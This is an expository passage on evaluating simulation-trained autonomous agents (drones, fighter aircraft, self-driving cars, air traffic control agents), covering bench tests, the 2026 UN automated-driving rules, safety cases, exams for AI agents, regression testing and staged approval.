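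### When the bench repeats the simulator's mistakes

Engineers often run the bench with the same model of the vehicle and its surroundings that they used in training, so the bench test can miss errors in that model. Suppose an aircraft needs 700 feet to pull out of a dive, but only 600 in the simulator. An agent trained there might learn to start pulling out at 650 feet. On the bench, the real computer gives the agent's command on time and the simulated aircraft clears the ground by 50 feet every time, but the real aircraft would hit the ground.

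In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a real racing drone using depth images from the simulator in which its agent had trained. The agent succeeded every time on all three tracks, but the test could not reveal errors peculiar to the real depth camera. The researchers then flew the drone with that camera and again reported 100 per cent success, this time over three flights per track. Nine flights without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 28 per cent. Laps were slower with the real camera, but the researchers had also lowered the target speed from over 10 metres a second to 8, so the lap times don't measure the simulator's error.

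A different simulator, built by another team from flight measurements, would make a shared mistake less likely. It needs the same evidence of credibility as any other simulator used in a safety case. Engineers can also play recorded sensor data into the real computer. This tests perception and timing well but control poorly, because the recording doesn't change when the agent turns.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests of a small car. It found that in some conditions, failures in one type of test did not carry over to another. Passing several types of test is therefore better evidence than passing one type repeatedly, but agreement between them is less convincing if they share a model.

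Bench tests are most useful when engineers understand the physics they have to simulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) tests agents that turn a small satellite, using representative flight hardware on a bench. A satellite's rotation is much easier to calculate than the airflow around a fighter in a hard turn, so the simulated part of the test is less likely to be wrong. The paper still recommends a flight test as the next step.

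### What a bench test can support in a safety case

| Requirement | What the bench can measure | What still needs a live test |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in time | Delays in the real computer and actuators under heavy load | Delays with real radio links, heat and vibration |
| Stay clear of instability | Extra delay the agent tolerates with the simulated vehicle | Whether the real vehicle responds in the same way |
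| Cope with faults | Response to each fault the engineers inject | Faults nobody listed, and how often faults occur |
| Sense accurately | Errors of the sensors on the bench | Errors in real light, weather and motion |

Bench tests give their strongest evidence about response time, because the simulator's physics hardly affects it. However, the longest delay in a log may not be the longest possible. By the 3/T rule, a day without a late response rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one every eight hours. Engineers can support a stricter claim by analysing the program. This is easier with a simple neural network, which does the same number of calculations for every input. MonoRace's control network, for example, has three layers of 64 units and runs 500 times a second on the flight controller.

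Engineers can measure the margin to instability by adding delay on the bench until the simulated vehicle starts to oscillate. If the agent's normal delay is 40 milliseconds and oscillation begins at a total of 100, the margin is 60 milliseconds. Engineers should repeat the test at different speeds, heights and loads, and with realistic sensor errors. A few flights with a small added delay, at a safe height and with a pilot ready to take over, could then show whether the real aircraft loses stability at the predicted rate.

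Fault tests are also best run mainly on the bench, where a crash does no damage. A useful criterion would specify the fault, how long it lasts and the worst acceptable result. For example, it might require that "after losing all images for half a second, the drone stays within one metre of its path". Engineers can run this test thousands of times, starting the fault at different moments. The results show how the agent responds to that fault in the simulated world, but engineers have to measure how often such faults occur in real operation.

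Live tests are essential for sensors that measure the outside world, so it mattered that the HAVE HEAT agent used live infrared data. They can also show whether the bench tests were realistic, if engineers record in flight the same delays and sensor errors that they measured on the bench. If the aircraft's data link sometimes takes 150 milliseconds and the bench never exceeded 60, the bench results don't cover all the conditions in which the agent has to work.

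## What an adequate evaluation standard must contain

A safety case can include flights, simulations, bench tests and process records. Engineers will probably keep disagreeing about which deserves the most weight, but they agree more on how to gather and judge the evidence. Any test record is weak if the scenarios don't resemble real service, or if developers chose the pass mark after seeing the results, marked their own work, left out failures or have since changed the agent. Tests can't rule out rare failures, so someone has to keep counting failures once the agent is in service. New United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles address most of these problems but leave a large gap on changed software.

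### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice on identical texts because countries belong to two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, manufacturers can sell vehicles from one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it and voted under a 1998 treaty that has no mutual recognition.

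UN Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 treaty, is not yet in force in early December 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within the six months allowed by the United Nations' treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), had expected entry into force to take about a month.

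Approval under the new rules has roughly five parts:

1. **Audit.** Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and control hazards throughout the vehicle's life.
2. **Safety case.** The manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes.
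3. **Test results.** The manufacturer supplies results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and has to show that its simulators are credible.
4. **Confirmatory tests.** The assessor chooses some scenarios and checks the manufacturer's claims.
5. **Reporting in service.** The vehicle stores safety data, and the manufacturer monitors its performance and reports on it.

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits learned systems, because developers could train an agent to pass a fixed test. But it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement, and the guide to interpreting the rules isn't due for adoption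 until March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September, British officials listed requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement.

The credibility check on simulators matters most for a simulation-trained agent. The European Union already had a similar check in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. That check covers what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational domain. A proposal to amend the UN text, dated two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. An assessor could then reject a simulated result for heavy snow if nobody had compared the simulator with a real car in snow.

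Regulators haven't agreed on how good a simulator must be before it can replace a physical test. At a UN workshop on that question, the unresolved points included credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Choosing scenarios and pass marks

Coverage is the degree to which tests include the situations an agent may meet. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, quotes the UN rules on it in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Under these rules, manufacturers must explain how they find and select scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations, system failures and conditions at the edge of the operational domain. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge coverage. The assessor considers simulation, track and road results together, so one kind of test can fill a gap in another.

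Road tests are one of the three required sources of evidence, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are "not evidence". But a mileage total doesn't show which situations the vehicle met.

A coverage figure can mislead too. Suppose engineers describe an operational domain by five kinds of weather, three light levels, six road types, four traffic densities and ten possible faults. Testing 95 per cent of the 3,600 combinations still leaves 180 untested. The figure also excludes any condition the engineers didn't list. An interceptor aircraft could have had 100 per cent coverage of wind, speed and target path in testing and still encountered its slow data link for the first time in flight.

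Coverage also gives rare and common combinations of conditions equal weight. That is sensible when looking for failures, but it gives the wrong failure rate, which depends on how often each combination occurs. A standard therefore needs two sets of scenarios, one chosen to expose weaknesses and one drawn at random from the conditions expected in service.

The UN rules leave the pass mark largely to the manufacturer. They set no "single, bright-line performance metric" (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), and draft guidance calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. This flexibility is reasonable because a slow airport shuttle and a motorway lorry need different targets. But a manufacturer that sees its results first can choose a target it has already met. An assessor could prevent this by requiring manufacturers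 to submit their targets, and their rules for discarding a test run, before testing starts.

*联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026) reports that China's national standard adds a common set of test scenarios to the UN method. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Common scenarios let regulators compare manufacturers directly, but developers can also train for them, so an assessor would need some unseen variations as well.

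### Who checks the safety case

Under the UN rules, an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, gives more detail on what a safety case should contain for autonomous products that operate without a human driver's supervision. It has long lists of topics, including sensor faults, machine learning, maintenance and misuse, and developers have to address each topic or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design, a test or an acceptable level of risk.

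Suppose a developer claims its drone will never enter a no-fly zone. Under UL 4600, the developer would need an argument for that claim, evidence for each step, and an account of what could make the argument fail, such as an outdated map or a lost GPS signal. The standard's lists help people notice hazards they would otherwise forget. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could meet it with a clear, complete argument for a risk that a regulator would refuse.

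People who write a safety case are also tempted to collect only favourable evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They had an independent adviser, so separation from the developer is not enough. An examiner also needs the time, data and authority to look for evidence against the claim.

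The UN's confirmatory tests give examiners some of that power. A European Commission proposal explaining them, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says that the assessor can choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational domain. Tests outside it are useful because a vehicle must detect when it has left the conditions it can handle. The proposal also allows confirmatory tests in simulation, provided the simulator can represent them. Tests run in the manufacturer's simulator may reproduce that simulator's errors.

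### An air traffic exam for AI agents

NATS, the main British air traffic control company, already has independent examiners for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts NATS's first course for trainee controllers so that AI agents can take the practical exam. Human trainees spend five months on the course and control simulated traffic in about 30 practice exercises. The requirements come from British aviation law.

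The course has 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems, that instructors assess in practical exercises. The researchers left out other objectives, on subjects like aviation law, that trainees demonstrate in written and oral exams. They then held 15 workshops over a year with controllers and instructors to turn the practical objectives into more detailed criteria for a machine. The resulting list has 64 entries, of which 39 are fully in scope, three are partly in scope and 22 are excluded.

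| Part of a controller's job | What the agents faced instead |
|---|---|
| Speaking clearly to pilots and checking that they repeat instructions correctly | Text commands in a fixed format |
| Deciding which radio message to send first | Any number of messages at once |
| Negotiating with neighbouring controllers | Agreements set in advance |
| Managing aircraft without a working transponder | A transponder on every aircraft |
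| Allowing for wind | Wind that engineers could switch off |

The researchers also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. Most of these choices make sense for an early test of conflict avoidance. But they make the controller's job easier by removing many of the mistakes by other people that a controller would have to correct, such as a misheard instruction.

Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not been able to practise on. Instructors watched and wrote a report on each run, grading four competencies on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory overall. There was no numerical pass mark, but an agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The agents were Hawk, which follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon, which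 uses an optimisation program to search for efficient routes.

| Agent and date of exam | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The assessor noted that, with both agents, aircraft always stayed the required distance apart, so both would have received full marks on a test that only counted violations. However, controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they give no further instructions. The assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this way for Hawk.

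Ninety minutes without a violation is very weak statistical evidence of safety, because by the 3/T rule the true rate could still be as high as two violations an hour at 95% confidence. The instructors learned more from the same 90 minutes because they could see how little margin the agents left. A fighter programme could use this kind of judgement by having pilots grade how an agent reaches a safe outcome, using criteria written before the flight.

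Expert judgement is only useful if experts agree. Carvell and colleagues gave at least seven instructors recordings of the same 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the instructors' rankings scored 0.64, far more than chance would produce. The instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. But one instructor could still pass what another would fail, which is a good argument for a second assessor.

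Hawk's improvement is a little less impressive than it looks in the table. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones twice. Between the two attempts, its developers read detailed reports on its mistakes and changed its logic in response. Hawk may really have become better at planning, but new exercises would have been a stronger test.

### Does an exam for people suit an agent?

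An exam covers only a small part of a job. Examiners can accept that for people because they know a lot about how people who pass behave in situations the exam didn't cover. A trainee who can keep two aircraft apart will still be able to do it when the call signs change. She will also understand that a pilot who sounds confused may need an instruction repeated, even if that never came up in an exercise. Human trainees then go through further training before they are allowed to control real traffic alone.

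An agent has none of this background. It might handle all three exercises and still fail when one aircraft starts half a mile further north. A college can follow its human graduates through their careers, but nobody yet knows whether agents that do well in this exam also control real traffic well. Neither Hawk nor Falcon was trained by reinforcement learning, so the trial gives no direct evidence about how a simulation-trained agent would perform.

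The exam is still useful for ruling agents out. An agent that cannot ensure separation in a beginner's exercise isn't ready for busier airspace, whatever its other abilities. A regulator can conclude much less from a pass, so an exam for agents should add tests that people don't need. Examiners could move every aircraft slightly, change names and delays, and repeat each exercise thousands of times. This would take little effort in simulation because an agent doesn't get tired, but someone would still have to turn the instructors' idea of safe technique into a rule that a program could apply to every run.

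An examiner may also mark an agent down just for being unlike a person. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon scored less well on controlling partly because it preferred highly optimised routes to orderly, repeatable ones. The lower mark is fair if a human may have to take over, because predictable routes are then a safety benefit, but otherwise the examiner needs a separate reason for it.

### Reporting every failure

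Carvell and colleagues publish bad grades as well as good ones, which makes their results easy to interpret. Lockheed Martin reported 27 intercepts in the HAVE HEAT flights but not the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. The 95 per cent upper bound on that rate would be 10.5 per cent if there were 27 attempts, and about 24 per cent if there were 30.

A full report would list every attempt, including those the crew stopped early, along with every intervention by a safety monitor or pilot and the software version involved. Testers sometimes have a good reason to exclude a run, such as a broken recorder, but they should state the exclusion rule before the test and report how many runs they excluded. Otherwise they could dismiss any flight that went badly as an "equipment problem". A military programme can give its examiner all of these details while keeping them secret from the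 public.

### What survives a change of software

Almost every programme changes its agent after testing begins. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which parts of the code a change affects and concentrate their new tests there. Retraining a neural network may alter all its weights, so engineers can't assume that any behaviour has stayed the same. Some of the older evidence, however, doesn't depend on the weights.

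| Evidence from before retraining | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Number of successful live tests | No, the new agent starts from zero |
| Mathematical proofs about the network's outputs | No, engineers must run the proofs again |
| Measurements of the simulator's accuracy | Yes, where the new agent stays within the conditions already checked |
| Delay in the computer and actuators | Yes, if the network's structure and the hardware are the same |
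| Tests of the safety monitor | Yes, if the monitor is the same and the new agent approaches limits in similar ways |
| Scenarios and pass marks | Yes, unless the developers trained on the scenarios |

Engineers can still use old flights to evaluate the new agent by feeding it every observation that the old one received and comparing their commands. If the commands are identical throughout, the new agent would have flown the same flight, so the old result applies to it too. Retraining usually changes some commands, though, and a small difference early in a flight can lead to a very different position later.

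The usual answer is a regression test, in which engineers run the new version on scenarios that the old one has already faced. Suppose they run both on 100,000 simulated scenarios:

| | New agent succeeds | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent succeeds | 99,750 | 50 |
| Old agent fails | 150 | 50 |

Retraining might halve an agent's failures from 200 to 100 but also create 50 failures in situations that the old agent handled safely, perhaps including some that pilots had learned to trust it with. Engineers who looked only at the overall failure rate would miss these new failures. A standard should require them to report new failures separately and explain each one.

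Regression tests are good at catching the return of a known fault, but they can't carry over the old agent's reliability record. The reason is an inequality like the one for simulators:

P(new agent fails) ≤ P(old agent fails) + P(new agent fails where old agent succeeds)

Suppose that long service has shown the first term on the right to be below one in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second term is also below one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 representative scenarios without a new failure. Testing the new agent from scratch would take just as many. Engineers can run the scenarios in simulation overnight, but then the result depends on the simulator.

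### Proven in use

Some safety standards let a good service record replace part of the evidence about how a component was developed. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, calls this a proven-in-use argument. The component must be unchanged, or its maker must show that any changes don't affect safety. Its new use must resemble the old one, and the maker must have had a reliable way of hearing about failures.

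The standard requires a lot of service. For the most safety-critical functions, the target is less than one relevant incident in a billion hours, with 70 per cent confidence. If T is the number of hours without an incident and λ is the target rate, then

e^(−λT) = 0.3, so T ≈ 1.2/λ = 1.2 billion hours

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach this total in three years. That is feasible for a brake controller that stays the same for a decade, but not for an agent that gets new weights every week or for a fleet of a few hundred fighters. The Nimrod inquiry shows that informal versions of the argument can fail too, since 30 years of flying had not established that the aircraft was free of a fatal fault.

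### Fly, fix, fly

Fighter programmes have changed their software quickly. By DefenseScoop's figures, the Air Combat Evolution teams changed 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 4,800 per flight. The published accounts don't give a separate figure for the agents. According to AFRL, engineers could switch the X-62A from one programme's agents to another's in minutes during the December 2022 flights. For Have Remy, Lockheed Martin says its engineers developed, debugged and tested updates in hours, then sent them to the aircraft "with confidence that the system would perform as expected".

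There is a strong case for working this way during development, because engineers can fix a fault that a flight exposes while the aircraft, crew and instruments are still in place, then repeat the same manoeuvre. If they had to wait months for approval, the crew would spend those months flying an agent known to be faulty. Hefron, who managed Air Combat Evolution, credited the upgraded X-62A with bringing forward full-scale flight tests by at least a year. The crew's safety depended mainly on the safety trips and the pilot, neither of which had to be approved again for every new agent.

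Developers can also run many simulated regression tests within hours. The Air Combat Evolution teams developed methods to train agents to follow safety and combat-training rules, and to test whether they did. The rules covered collisions, the aircraft's limits and clear lines of fire. Such rules make a good regression test because they stay the same when the agent changes.

The argument against changing versions rapidly is that little evidence accumulates about each one. After a single successful flight, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a version's failure rate is still 95 per cent. A computer may be able to run millions of scenarios within hours, but an independent reviewer would have little time to check whether they were the right ones.

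Repeated attempts also weaken the test itself. Suppose that an exam would wrongly pass one unsafe agent in 20. If a developer submits 20 different unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The developer could then certify the agent that passed by luck. Even an honest team can do this unintentionally if it adjusts an agent until it handles the test points it used to fail, because those points have then become training material.

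Both sides can have most of what they want if the programme separates development from evaluation. During development, engineers can change the agent as often as they like and use the flights to find faults and improve the simulator. They then freeze one version, and the examiner tests it on scenarios the engineers haven't seen. If it fails and they retrain it, the count starts again with new scenarios, and the examiner's report includes the earlier failure. This slows the work only when the developers want to make a claim about safety.

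The UN group has left the problem of updates after approval for a second phase, whose list includes "system updates and thresholds" and AI systems that perform the whole driving task with a single model. Draft amendments are due by January 2029. Japanese officials have pointed out that single-model systems make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause, which would also make it hard to prove that an update had fixed it.

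In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer manages its AI, including data, training, testing and control of changes, so that each new model would not need fresh approval. This would be practical for companies that update their fleets often, but a manufacturer with excellent procedures could still release a model with 50 new failures. A better threshold for re-approval would be based on how much the agent's behaviour changes in regression tests. Small changes could go ahead under the audit, but any new failure in a critical scenario would require review by the examiner.

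### Monitoring after approval

Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers can track crashes and also warning signs such as near misses, which are much more common. UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators and links them to particular claims in the safety case. If the safety case depends on a car almost never braking later than planned, and fleet data show late braking every day, the argument has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

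An indicator has to be related to real danger. The European Commission tested candidate indicators on SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but a learned driver may crash in situations where a person wouldn't, and an indicator based on human crashes could miss those situations. Crashes are also so rare that most of the alarms from even an accurate indicator will be false.

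A standard should also set the level of a monitored indicator at which the manufacturer must investigate, restrict the vehicle or withdraw it, and should do so before anyone has a financial stake in the result. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, supports the UN rules but calls them the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

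### Permission in stages

A regulator can also avoid a single yes-or-no decision by letting an agent do more as the evidence grows. A typical sequence might be:

1. In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and chooses actions, but a human or an existing system stays in control.
2. In supervised operation, the agent acts while a person is ready to take over.
3. In restricted operation, it acts alone in a small part of its operational domain, such as good weather over empty land.
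4. The regulator adds further conditions one at a time.

Shadow operation exposes the agent to real sensors and real traffic at almost no risk, but the agent's decisions are never carried out. If the agent would have turned left and the pilot turned right, the next observation shows the result of turning right. Engineers can count disagreements, but they need a simulator to estimate what the left turn would have led to. Supervised operation avoids this problem until the supervisor steps in, because the agent's own decisions are carried out.

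With no prior evidence, a system that has run without failure for a given number of hours has only even odds of running that long again without one. A regulator who lets the total hours double at each stage therefore accepts even odds of a failure each time. Starting from 1,000 supervised hours, the total would have to double 22 times to pass the 3 billion hours that the aviation limit requires. Good prior evidence improves those odds. Without it, the regulator should allow large increases in hours only where a failure would do little harm or a safety monitor could contain it.

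The obvious objection is that the public becomes part of the experiment. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, who chose to get in, a cyclist beside it has not agreed to anything. At the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet covering Waymo's 271 million miles would be involved in about three deaths. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in about six, and even then the evidence might take years to become clear.

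Supporters can answer that people would otherwise have driven many of those miles themselves. On that view, the experiment causes three extra deaths if the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers, causes none if they are equally safe, and prevents deaths if they are safer, so delaying safer cars also leads to deaths. I find this persuasive for trips that replace human driving, once earlier stages have given good reason to think the agent is no worse. The argument is much weaker for trips that nobody would otherwise have made, and it doesn't justify denying a say to the people exposed to the risk.

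Military programmes can delay deciding how much risk the public should bear by flying early tests over ranges where almost everyone at risk has volunteered, as the X-62A programme does. Evidence from those tests covers only flights over a range. Before an uncrewed fighter can cross a populated area on its way to a range, a regulator has to decide how much risk the people below should bear, and the developer should not set that limit.
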